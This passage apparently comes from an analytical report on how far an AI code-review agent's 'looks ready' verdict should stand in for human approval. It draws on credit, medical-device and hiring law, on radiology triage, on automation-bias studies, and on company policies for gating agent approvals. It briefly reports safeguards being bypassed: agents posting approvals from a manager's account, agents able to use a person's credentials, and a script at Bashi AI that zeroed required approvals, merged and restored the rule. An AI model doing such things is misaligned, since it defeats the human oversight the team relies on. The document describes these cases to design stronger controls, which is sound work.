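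A second signal helps most when it doesn't depend on the same information as the first. VioGén's lethal-violence scale uses answers from the same form, so it can correct for a badly weighted formula but can't catch a threat that the officer never heard about. A new complaint brings new information, but usually after another attack. In the most worrying cases, the form also recommends a forensic assessment, which draws on more than the police interview. However, Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that some of the units that assess victims are overloaded and others don't exist yet. In PRAIM, the software doesn't reopen a scan it has tagged "normal", so the only protection against a wrong tag is that two radiologists still read the scan.

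Disagreeing takes more work than agreeing in all three systems, and PRAIM suggests that even a little extra work can change what people do. Radiologists switched software partly because their usual program had a better zoom and made it easier to share marks with colleagues at a consensus conference. The difference is much larger for police officers. If an officer raises a rating to extreme instead of accepting "low", somebody has to find the staff to guard a woman day and night, and the protocol even sets out what to do when that exceeds the unit's capacity. A developer who doubts "ready to approve" has to read the code and find a fault, which takes more work than clicking to accept.

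## Laws that treat advice as a decision

A radiologist signs every report in MASAI, and a police officer confirms every VioGén rating, so both would count as human decisions under a law based only on signatures. Some laws, in areas such as credit, hiring and medicine, instead depend on how far the advice determined the outcome, or whether the person could have checked the advice. To write them, legislators had to define when advice amounts to a decision. A software team faces the same problem with an agent's "looks ready", although these laws weren't written for code review.

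### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision significantly affects them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it made no such decisions because it calculated how likely people were to repay, and banks decided whether to lend.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The woman who brought the case had failed to get a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's main evidence, that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

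The court worried about a gap in protection. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling therefore puts duties on the company that produces the score as well as on the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

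A bank might try to avoid the ruling by having a clerk look at each applicant's salary before following the score. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* notes that it is unclear what "draws strongly" means in practice. A court could check how often the clerk departs from the score, but that rate, like VioGén's 95% agreement rate, wouldn't show whether the clerk had investigated anyone.

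The right also works better against flags than against all-clears. Someone who is refused a loan has a reason to complain, but someone who gets one because of a mistakenly high score has none, at least until they can't afford the repayments.

### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, emergency patient triage and police assessments of who might become a victim of crime. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. *Guiding AI in radiology*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, lists the tasks that can qualify: narrow procedural tasks, preparation for a human check, improvements to completed human work, and alerts about deviations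 from earlier decisions. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

Translating a job applicant's documents would probably count as preparation. Ranking the applicants probably wouldn't, even if a manager makes the final choice.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* considers a harder case, software that moves brain scans with suspected bleeding to the top of a radiologist's list. The manufacturer says the software only organizes work, since it makes no diagnosis and a radiologist still reads every scan in full. The paper argues that the software does have a material influence, because the order affects how soon patients get care and a patient whose bleeding it misses may wait longer. Medical devices mostly come under the Act through product-safety law rather than Annex III, so the example is better evidence of what "material influence" means than of how a regulator would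 classify this product.

The exemption's main weakness is that the provider decides whether its own product qualifies. The provider has to document its reasoning, but it does so before the product goes on sale, when it can't know how customers will behave. A tool the provider honestly describes as preparatory can become decisive once busy users stop checking its output.

For systems that remain high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. The trial in Pakistan suggests that an on-screen warning and a training course would not be enough to satisfy this last requirement, because its physicians had 20 hours of AI training and still made more wrong diagnoses when the advice was wrong.

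These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

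### Can the clinician check the basis?

In the United States, software that advises doctors isn't regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information and support a health professional's judgment without directing it. The fourth criterion is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so doesn't rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that isn't legally binding.

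FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by disclosing the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and validation results. The software should also point out missing patient information. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces an example from the guidance that fails the criterion. After a mammogram, a program suggests follow-up options to a clinician who has enough time and training to assess them. But it doesn't adequately disclose what it took from the patient's record, who was in its training data, or which factors mattered most. The clinician can't properly check its suggestions, so FDA would regulate the program as a device.

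FDA also considers urgency. At a town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials explained that software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may fall outside the agency's oversight, but a version that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion. FDA reasons that people under time pressure rely too much on software because they can't consider other information. It still hasn't said which decisions are time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

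FDA cites only a 2004 conference paper for its account of automation bias. Newer evidence suggests that time alone doesn't solve the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six written cases, so they were not working under emergency conditions.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, so a developer can meet it without changing how anyone behaves. Clinicians could ignore the method and validation studies even if the developer published them in full. The dermatology experiment also suggested that showing people evidence can make them more likely to accept wrong advice. Disclosure is still necessary, because even a diligent clinician can't review a basis that the developer has kept secret.

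The 2026 guidance also relaxed FDA's approach to software that gives a single answer. Such software normally fails the third criterion, because one specific answer directs the clinician's judgment. FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic. A developer could stretch this policy by declaring that its preferred answer is the only appropriate one.

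### Reordering a queue and removing cases from it

Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, so the FDA regulates it as a device. For this software, the important distinction is between changing the order in which radiologists read scans and deciding which scans they can skip.

In 2018, FDA created a category for triage software when it authorized ContaCT, a program that alerts specialists to suspected strokes. According to FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), a device in this category "does not remove cases from a reading queue". It works alongside the usual standard of care, which remains the default for every patient. Developers must test whether their software improves triage, for example by getting urgent scans read sooner. FDA also recognized that an alert about one patient may delay the review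 of another's scan.

Software that rules scans out doesn't fit this category. US law puts a new type of device in the strictest class, which requires FDA approval before sale, unless the FDA reclassifies it. So a developer that wants to remove scans from the queue can't simply show that its product resembles ContaCT.

Rule-out software is also harder to evaluate, as FDA scientists and a colleague explain in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023). Researchers usually take scans that radiologists have already read and calculate what would have happened if the AI had removed some of them. In this simulation, removing scans can never increase the number of cancers caught or the number of false recalls, so the result is nearly always a trade-off. Someone has to decide how many avoided false recalls justify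 one missed cancer.

Fan and colleagues used a figure of 162, which one of them, Craig Abbey, had helped estimate in an earlier study of how American radiologists work. They applied it to a US study of an AI that would have removed 19.3% of scans. At that study's rates, using the AI to screen 100,000 women would lead to about 3.5 more missed cancers and 700 fewer false recalls, or roughly 200 avoided recalls per additional missed cancer. That is slightly better than 162, but the difference was too small to establish that the AI helped.

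Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, separate the cancers that an AI wrongly rules out from those that its use would newly cause people to miss. They applied an open-source model to 114,229 past mammograms:

| Share of scans removed | Cancers among the removed scans | Of these, caught by radiologists at the time |
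|---|---|---|
| 75% | 223 | 141 |
| 36% | 49 | 30 |

The last column shows the downside of removing the human check. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that the stricter threshold, which removes 36% of scans, would not increase missed cancers overall if radiologists with fewer scans to read caught 30% of the cancers they otherwise miss. The 30% is hypothetical, and nobody knows the true figure.

Vara, whose software PRAIM tested, has received European certification for a system that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara says that seven years of performance monitoring support the certification and that it sets and tracks the system's threshold separately at each site.

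It is easy to check whether software reorders scans or removes them, but that distinction doesn't determine how carefully anyone reads the scans at the bottom of the queue. If a hospital kept every scan on the list but let its radiologists merely glance at the low-priority ones, the software would still qualify as triage, although much of the human check would be gone.

### Hiring tools in New York and California

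New York City's Local Law 144 covers software whose scores or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer must then have the tool audited for bias no more than a year before using it and publish information about the audit, according to testimony by the head of the enforcing agency (Mayuga, *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*, 2025). The employer must also notify candidates.

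The audit compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. This comparison is suited to detecting the kind of bias found in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which was visible only across many shortlists.

The test is easy to avoid because it depends on the weight an employer gives the output. An employer can say that its recruiters give the AI's score no more weight than the résumé, and the recruiters may believe it. In Wilson's experiment, some people who considered the recommendations unimportant followed them anyway.

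Compliance also seems to be poor. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI (Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). An outsider can't tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or doesn't use AI at all.

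California's privacy regulations set a different test. They cover important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing, education and health care, when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business does this if it acts on the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From January 1, 2027, businesses covered by the rules must notify people, explain the technology's use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

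An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the final version dropped this. The change matters because people can examine other information and still defer to the AI. Wilson's participants had résumés to read and could choose anyone, so they might well count as involved under the final rule, even though they followed biased recommendations. California's separate civil rights regulations on employment are broader, since they apply even to systems that only facilitate a human decision, but they restrict discrimination and don't require a particular kind of human review.

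### Applying the tests to "looks ready"

None of these laws covers an ordinary code review. But suppose that a team borrowed their tests to decide when an agent's "looks ready" should count as more than advice. The table shows what would follow, with the legal duties adapted to software:

| Test | When "looks ready" would count | What the team or its supplier would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Approvers draw strongly on it | Explain how the agent reached its verdict and let people contest it |
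| AI Act | It materially influences approval | Design the review so that people can question and override the verdict |
| FDA's fourth criterion | The approver can't check its basis in the time available | Show that the agent is safe and effective before using it |
| Local Law 144 | It outweighs every other criterion | Commission a yearly audit, publish the results and tell developers about the agent |
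| California's privacy rules | The approver doesn't analyze the verdict and other relevant information | Give notice, explain the agent's role and offer a review without it |

For the SCHUFA test, the team could hide the verdict on a random sample of changes and compare how reviewers treat those changes with how they treat the rest. It would learn more this way than by counting how often approval follows "looks ready", because most changes are sound and would likely be approved anyway.

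Under the AI Act's test, the supplier might describe the verdict as preparation for a human review. That description would be plausible if the agent only summarized the change, but much less plausible if colleagues approved changes because of its verdict.

A bare "looks ready" would fail FDA's fourth criterion. The agent would at least have to list the files it had read, the files it had skipped, the tests it had run and its miss rate on similar changes. Even then, its advice on an urgent fix during an outage might fail the criterion because nobody would have time to check it.

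FDA's distinction between reordering and removing would separate systems that otherwise look similar. An agent that puts the riskiest pull requests at the top of the queue is doing triage. Meta's RADAR and the Claude Code team's classifier can remove the human approval requirement, so they are closer to rule-out software and would need stronger evidence. Copilot's approval assessment leaves every change in the queue, so it would face lighter requirements even if colleagues barely looked at the changes marked ready.

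Local Law 144's test would be the easiest to avoid. A team could declare that the verdict and the automated tests carry equal weight, and the verdict would no longer count as a decision.

California's test comes closest to describing the colleague who reads "ready", glances at the changed lines and clicks approve. That colleague has the authority to reject the change but hasn't analyzed it, so the approval probably wouldn't count as human involvement. To apply the test, the team would need to know what the colleague had read, which GitHub's approval log doesn't record.

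## Limits on what an agent's verdict may settle

A team can limit what an agent's verdict on the login fix may change, even though it can't see how much of the fix a colleague read before approving it. The team can decide whether "looks ready" removes any check, for which files and for how long, and whose account the agent posts it from.

### Adding checks but never removing them

Under the simplest limit, an agent's verdict may add to the checking a change would otherwise get but may not reduce it. The agent may request revisions, ask for another reviewer or send the change to a specialist. Spain has a similar rule for police officers, who may raise a VioGén rating but not lower it.

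Claude's code review, as Anthropic launched it in March 2026, came close to this. It comments on bugs and leaves approval to people. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, Claude's check on GitHub always ends as "neutral", rather than as a success or failure, so it never blocks a merge. A team that wants serious bugs to block merging can write a script that reads how many Claude found and fails a separate check. Claude's findings can then block a merge, but they can't lift a block that is already there.

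The drawback is that people still approve every change. Anthropic puts the average review at about 20 minutes and $15–25, so a team with 400 pull requests a week would pay $6,000–10,000 a week without saving any reviewer's time. False alarms would also hold up sound changes, so a person must be able to overrule the script.

One-way authority can fail even if everyone follows it. Anthropic tells administrators that Claude posts a short confirmation comment when it finds nothing. That comment has no effect on the merge rule, but it may influence the colleague reviewing the change. One-way authority sets how many people must approve a change, but it doesn't control how carefully they check it after an all-clear. Removing the comment would probably help only a little, because reviewers would soon learn that no comment means no findings.

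GitHub treats a neutral conclusion as a success for other checks that depend on it. Claude's check ends as neutral even when the review crashes or times out, and the failure appears only in the check's title. A script that reads only the conclusion can't distinguish a clean review from one that never finished.

A stricter option is to gate the comments themselves. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for the LLVM compiler project, would ban review tools that publish comments no person has reviewed. This would stop tools from posting a careless "looks ready" on their own, but it would also delay useful warnings, and a busy person could still forward a "looks ready" without checking it.

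### Treating an all-clear as a privileged operation

A team that wants to save reviewers' time has to let the agent waive some reviews. The team can treat the verdict "nobody needs to review this" as a privileged operation, like deleting a database, which software permits only for certain accounts and under set conditions.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, limits what its Rubber Stamper bot can approve. The bot follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. According to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*, it can approve clean reverts, which undo an earlier change exactly, and changes to harmless file types. Google's *Rubber-Stamper* (2025) adds that a revert must normally come within seven days of the original change, and that teams can list files that always need a human reviewer.

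Chromium's bot can replace the ordinary reviewer of a revert but never the file's owner, the person responsible for that part of the code. If it replaced both, anyone able to create a revert could undo a security fix without involving anyone else. An owner can still merge a revert with only the bot's approval. Chromium also decided to keep human review for documentation because its senior leaders thought the gain in quality was worth the delay. Teams that let an agent approve documentation first because they assume it doesn't matter may want to consider that reason.

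Whether a change is "low risk" is a matter of opinion, unlike whether a revert is exact, which code can check. Companies that let a language model judge risk therefore usually put fixed limits around the model. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes the limits at Ona, which sells coding agents, and *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes those at Rewind, a backup company. Vercel also has its own limits, as does PostHog, the analytics company that published *10,000 PRs a month is easy*.

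| Company | Changes that always go to a person | Share of changes an agent approves |
|---|---|---|
| Ona | 1,000 lines or more; database migrations; login and permission logic; infrastructure; audit logging | Not given |
| Rewind | Authentication, secrets, encryption and the approval rules themselves; more than about 10,000 lines | About 40% |
| Vercel | 100 files or more; files with designated owners | 58% |
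| PostHog | Any that contain a word from a list covering security, privacy and similar topics | 20% |

These systems are cheap. PostHog's costs about $300 a month, or roughly 30 cents for each change it approves. At Ona, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes.

The companies disagree about how much the size of a change matters. North argues that size has almost nothing to do with risk, since a 12-line database migration can take down a service while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be harmless. PagerDuty, which makes software for handling outages, likewise warns that one line of billing code can matter more than a long documentation update. But CRBugBench found that agents miss more bugs in larger changes. Size is therefore a better guide to whether an agent will find a bug than to how much damage the bug would do. A team could reasonably use file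 paths to limit the damage and a line limit to keep changes small enough for the agent to review.

Fixed limits can't catch everything the model misses. At Rewind, ordinary code turns the AI reviewers' findings into a decision, so an auditor can see why a change passed. But if the reviewers overlook a bug, the code has no finding to act on and approves the change. Phamous and colleagues report that Vercel's classifier rates a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of risk. The classifier rated 92% of security changes as high risk, so the other 8% would have reached a person only if a fixed limit applied.

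North reports that when people also reviewed changes the bot had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time. This is weak evidence that the limits are in the right place, because reviewers could have seen the bot's verdict before giving their own. The bot posted its verdict on the pull request even during the trial week, when it could not approve changes.

Capping how many changes an agent can clear limits the damage while a fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a bad update makes an agent clear everything, 10% of changes have a defect, and the team takes five days to notice. If the agent clears 80 changes a day, 40 defects get through with only the agent's approval. With a cap of 20 a day, 10 do. Meta's RADAR has caps of this kind for individual runbooks. However, sound changes beyond the cap must wait for a person, and a cap does not prevent a single very bad approval.

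### When an all-clear should expire

An agent's all-clear should expire when someone edits the change it covers, as Copilot's formal approval and Rubber Stamper's approval do. GitHub doesn't describe an expiry for Copilot's informal "ready".

When approvals expire, reviewers have to repeat work. Manji reports that in less than three weeks at Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals, 29 of them because someone had brought the change up to date with the main code. Such an update can matter, since a fix that worked with last week's code may conflict with this week's. But frequent re-approvals may teach people to approve changes without looking. Chromium has tried a compromise. *PSA* (2022), a notice to its developers, announced that a review would lapse when a later version added or removed files. This spares reviewers some repetition, but an edit within the same files can be just as dangerous.

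The renewed approval can also cover less than the original. When a developer updates a change at Rewind, the bot by default checks only whether its earlier findings are resolved. This costs about a tenth as much as a full review and avoids endless new complaints. But if the developer fixes the reported bug and introduces another, the bot may approve code it has never properly reviewed. A safer rule would allow the short review only when the update is confined to the lines flagged in the earlier findings.

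### Who may change the definition of "low risk"

Editing the approval rules can remove more checks than any single verdict by an agent. At Ona, the head of product design and engineering must approve changes to the criteria or the agent's prompt. Replacing the AI model also counts as a policy change, which makes sense because some upgraded models in CRBugBench missed bugs that their predecessors had caught.

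Rewind keeps the rules in a protected file that can be changed only with human review. Engineers can suppress a type of finding they consider noise, but the suppression lapses after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. A manager or technical lead spends about half an hour a week on these decisions.

*PR Routing & Approval* describes a further safeguard in an approval agent from Cursor, which makes a code editor. The agent ignores any edit to the approval policy made in the pull request it is judging. Otherwise, a developer could add the payment folder to the safe list and change the payment code in the same request. The weak point is the agent's own settings, because every member can edit the agent on Cursor's Team plans. On Enterprise plans, only administrators can.

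Instructions to an AI reviewer deserve the same protection, even if the reviewer can't approve anything. A file called REVIEW.md can tell Claude which folders to skip and which problems to treat as minor. One new line there could stop warnings about a whole class of bugs, and human reviewers would see only that Claude reported fewer problems. GitHub recommends human review of agents' configuration files because a single change can affect many sessions. The person approving a change may still find its effects hard to predict, so the team should first run the new version on old code changes with known bugs.

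### Accounts for agents, approvals from people

Limits on an agent's approvals work only if GitHub can distinguish those approvals from a person's. It couldn't at Bashi AI, because agents used their manager's account. Each agent therefore needs its own account, but Manji points out that this isn't enough. On GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews, so the merge rule has to specify whose approvals count.

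GitHub (2022) addressed an early version of the problem with a setting that stops automatic scripts from supplying a required approval. It still allowed these approvals by default to avoid breaking existing setups. A team can now go further by requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as owners, or by requiring approvals from a designated group made up only of people.

SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for software security, requires at its highest level that two "trusted persons", defined as humans, agree to the final version of every change. The standard allows permanent exceptions for trusted bots, such as those that update dependencies. A company could therefore formally comply while a growing share of its changes were made under this exception.

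The main drawback is waiting for a second person, which is hardest on small teams. Ona tries to avoid the wait by letting the agent approve while a person always clicks "merge". But Stark attributes the faster pace to authors now merging while the work is still fresh in their minds. The person who clicks may therefore be the author, in which case no other person has read the change.

A people-only rule also fails if an agent can use a person's password or access key. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, warns that GitHub can't detect this. Exemptions can also defeat the rule. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes an option that excuses chosen accounts or apps from every rule and "silently skips enforcement", without the prominent audit record that an emergency bypass leaves. At Bashi AI, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored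 the rule ten seconds later. Agents should therefore have no access to the merge settings.

### What a verdict should state

The colleague can't tell from "Ready to approve" which version the agent read, what it ran or what it didn't check. A more useful verdict on the login fix might read: "I reviewed version 7c1e. I read the three changed files and the code that calls them. I ran the login tests, which passed. I did not check the mobile app." The colleague could then start by checking the mobile app.

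Some review tools already have some of these limits. Qodex creates a new check for each version of a change, so an old result doesn't carry over to new code. Hyrax shows "Not rated" if it hasn't read the whole pull request. But Hyrax reports success when its risk rating is below 4 out of 10. The rating is only advisory, according to its documentation, but a reader could easily mistake the reported success for approval.

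Cursor's approval agent can consider the findings of separate agents that look for bugs and security problems. If one of them is still running after about eight minutes, the approval agent doesn't approve the change. But if one of them skipped the latest version, the approval agent decides without that agent's findings, so the colleague needs to know which checks were skipped. By default, Cursor also reports a successful check when the approval agent finishes without approving, so a green tick may mean only that the approval agent ran.

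The US rule on radiology triage software (Federal Register, 2020) similarly requires labeling that describes situations in which the device may fail. A coding agent's label might warn that the agent is more likely to miss bugs in large changes and bugs that depend on code elsewhere.

The alternative is to show findings with no overall verdict. Claude's review does this when it finds bugs, listing each one by severity. But Anthropic's sample instructions have Claude open its summary with "No blocking issues" if it found only minor points, which is an overall verdict. A team could use the same instructions to ask Claude to list what it didn't check.

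Busy people may skip to the end of a longer verdict. Details can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the citations may have done in the dermatology experiment. Software should at least compile the list of files and tests from the agent's activity log, so that the list doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Even then, the agent may have opened a file without checking it, as CRBugBench showed.

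### Reviewers that miss different things

A second reviewer helps most when it tends to miss different defects than the author does. The team can choose a reviewer that differs from the author in context, model or method.

The easiest option is to give the reviewer a different context. Ona's reviewing agent works in a separate environment and doesn't share the author's session. But in Song's experiment, a fresh session had no significant benefit, so this alone probably won't help much.

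Using a different model is more likely to help, though models share many errors. Rewind tried requiring a second review from GitHub's Copilot, then made it optional because Copilot held up good changes with standard messages saying it couldn't review them. North saw no safety benefit, but a short trial could easily miss a rare bug that only the second model would catch. Rewind could also have sent those changes to a person, since it is useful to know that Copilot couldn't review a change that is about to skip human review.

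Checking the work by a different method probably offers the most independence. For the login fix, a test could log in, wait past the point where the bug used to end the session and check that the customer is still logged in. The result doesn't depend on how any model reads the code, but it does depend on who designed the test, because an agent that misunderstood the request may build the same misunderstanding into its tests. The test also covers only what someone thought to try, so it would show that the session lasts long enough but not that the customer can still log out.

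### A policy for four outputs

To decide which outputs need a gate, a team can ask who would do less checking because of each one, and what could go wrong if it were mistaken. Rewind did something similar before it let its bot approve changes, listing 13 ways the system could fail and rating the likelihood and worst credible impact of each. This table applies the approach to the team that runs the web shop:

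| Output | Who relies on it | Check it can remove | Worst credible error | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review: "looks ready" | The colleague who approves the change | Reading the code | A login bug exposes customers' accounts | A named person must approve. The agent may block or escalate. |
| Risk score: "low" | The rule that sets the number of reviewers | The second review | A faulty payment change gets only one reviewer | File paths set the minimum. The score can only raise it. |
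| Closing a bug report as a duplicate | Maintainers who work through the open reports | Reading the report | A new security hole is closed as a copy of an old, harmless bug | The agent links the reports. A person closes any that could involve security. |
| Incident summary: "contained" | The manager who decides when to end the response | Examining the logs | The team stops work while customer data is still leaking | The agent drafts the timeline with links to the logs. A named engineer confirms that the leak has stopped. |

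The agent's outputs have different gates because they remove different checks. A risk score needs no human approval if it can only add reviewers. This limit reduces the time the team saves, since a low score can never exempt a harmless change to a payment file from review. The team could later let the score reduce the number of reviewers for a few file types, if it has measured how often a "low" score is wrong for those types.

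Closing a report is also a write action, so a permission system could require approval for it. But the system would probably rate the action as minor because anyone with access can reopen the report, which doesn't help if nobody reads it again. For ordinary bugs, the agent could close the report as a duplicate and invite the reporter to object, which takes the maintainers almost no effort. This approach fails when the reporter doesn't reply or is an automatic scanner.

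Most of an agent's incident summary needs no gate. If the agent writes that errors began at 14:02, an engineer can check the time against the log, and a small mistake may not matter. A conclusion that the incident is contained does need a gate, because people stop investigating once they accept it. The gate applies only to that conclusion, so the team can circulate the rest of the summary immediately. The gate fails if the engineer confirms the conclusion by reading the summary instead of the logs.

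### Would this bring back approval fatigue?

The obvious objection to requiring approval for every comment is that people already have too many approval prompts, and this would add more. Cursor warns that after enough prompts "people stop reading carefully", and gives this as a reason for letting a classifier review agents' actions.

The policy avoids this by gating only outputs that remove a check. An agent working on the login fix can ask questions, report bugs and summarize the code without anyone's permission. Many of the gates need no prompt because software can enforce file limits, expiry dates and account rules. If a colleague already has to approve the fix, refusing to count the agent's verdict as an approval doesn't add another prompt.

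Having another agent answer approval prompts reduces the load on people but doesn't remove the need for a gate. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second agent can decide on requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The second agent's approval still replaces a person's decision, so the same questions apply, including which actions it may approve and how often it is wrong.

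Well-chosen gates can leave people with fewer changes to approve. After Vercel let its agent approve low-risk changes, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Lighter workloads may have helped, but the agent had also started posting warnings on those changes, which could have prompted the concerns. The share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. One change caused an incident during the trial. The classifier had rated it high risk and sent it to a person, who approved it.

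## Keeping human checks working and auditing what was cleared

Sending risky changes to human reviewers, as Vercel does, works only if the reviewers check them, and a team can do several things to make that more likely. The team also needs a way to find defects in changes that an agent cleared and no person checked.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

A reviewer who has to form an opinion before seeing the agent's "ready" verdict can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested answering first as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that push people to think before accepting advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions and misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. In one design, participants answered first and could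 revise after seeing the suggestion. In the other two, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or clicked a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, 27% with a forcing design and 49% with no AI. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, the forcing designs made no significant difference. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

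In a later experiment, some people who had first judged a case correctly on their own switched to the wrong answer after seeing an AI's mistaken assessment. For *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with an AI that was wrong about the last one. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But once the first group had seen the assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2% were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step.

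Many people therefore reached the right answer and then abandoned it. A team could still use the first judgment by having software compare it with the final one. If a reviewer rejects the login fix but approves it after reading "ready", the software could send the fix to a second person for review.

In medicine, whether the AI or the physician went first made little difference to average scores. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference reliably. The AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so the trial mostly tested how physicians use good advice, rather than whether they catch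 bad advice.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI copied the physicians. When physicians entered their answers first, all three of their initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A team that wants two independent opinions on a change should therefore hide the reviewer's notes from the agent, in addition to hiding the agent's verdict from the reviewer.

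*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Judging first requires a full review each time and its benefit is uncertain, so it makes most sense for changes where a missed defect would be serious.

### Planting known errors

A team can measure its reviewers' attention by giving them changes with known defects. Anthropic did this for permission prompts in its trial with planted commands. The team behind the login fix could plant a faulty change marked "ready" and see whether the colleague catches it.

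The share of these planted defects that reviewers catch estimates h1, the catch rate after an all-clear. The escape formula includes h1, which can't be calculated from an approval log. Planting similar defects without a verdict estimates h0. A team needs a fair number of both kinds of planted defect because small samples give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 36% to 81%.

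Planted defects should be realistic, and old bugs that got through review are a good source. Software must stop the planted changes from merging even if somebody approves them. The team should tell reviewers that it plants defects, but not which changes contain them. It should use the results to fix the process, because if the results are used to rank people, reviewers will put their effort into spotting the tests. Planting too many defects would spoil the measurement, since people look harder when they expect to find something.

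US laboratories that examine cervical smears test their screeners more openly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), screeners take tests on sets of 10 or 20 slides and need at least 90% to pass. Because they know they are being tested, a good score shows that they can recognize abnormal cells, but not that they look as carefully late in a normal workday.

### Limiting how much one person reviews

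People may check less carefully the more they review, as Anthropic's trial and the GitHub review records suggested. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail.

Cervical screening has fixed workload limits. Federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. In August, New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed revisions that set a maximum of 80 gynecologic slides over a working day of at least eight hours. At that limit, a screener working eight hours has six minutes per slide.

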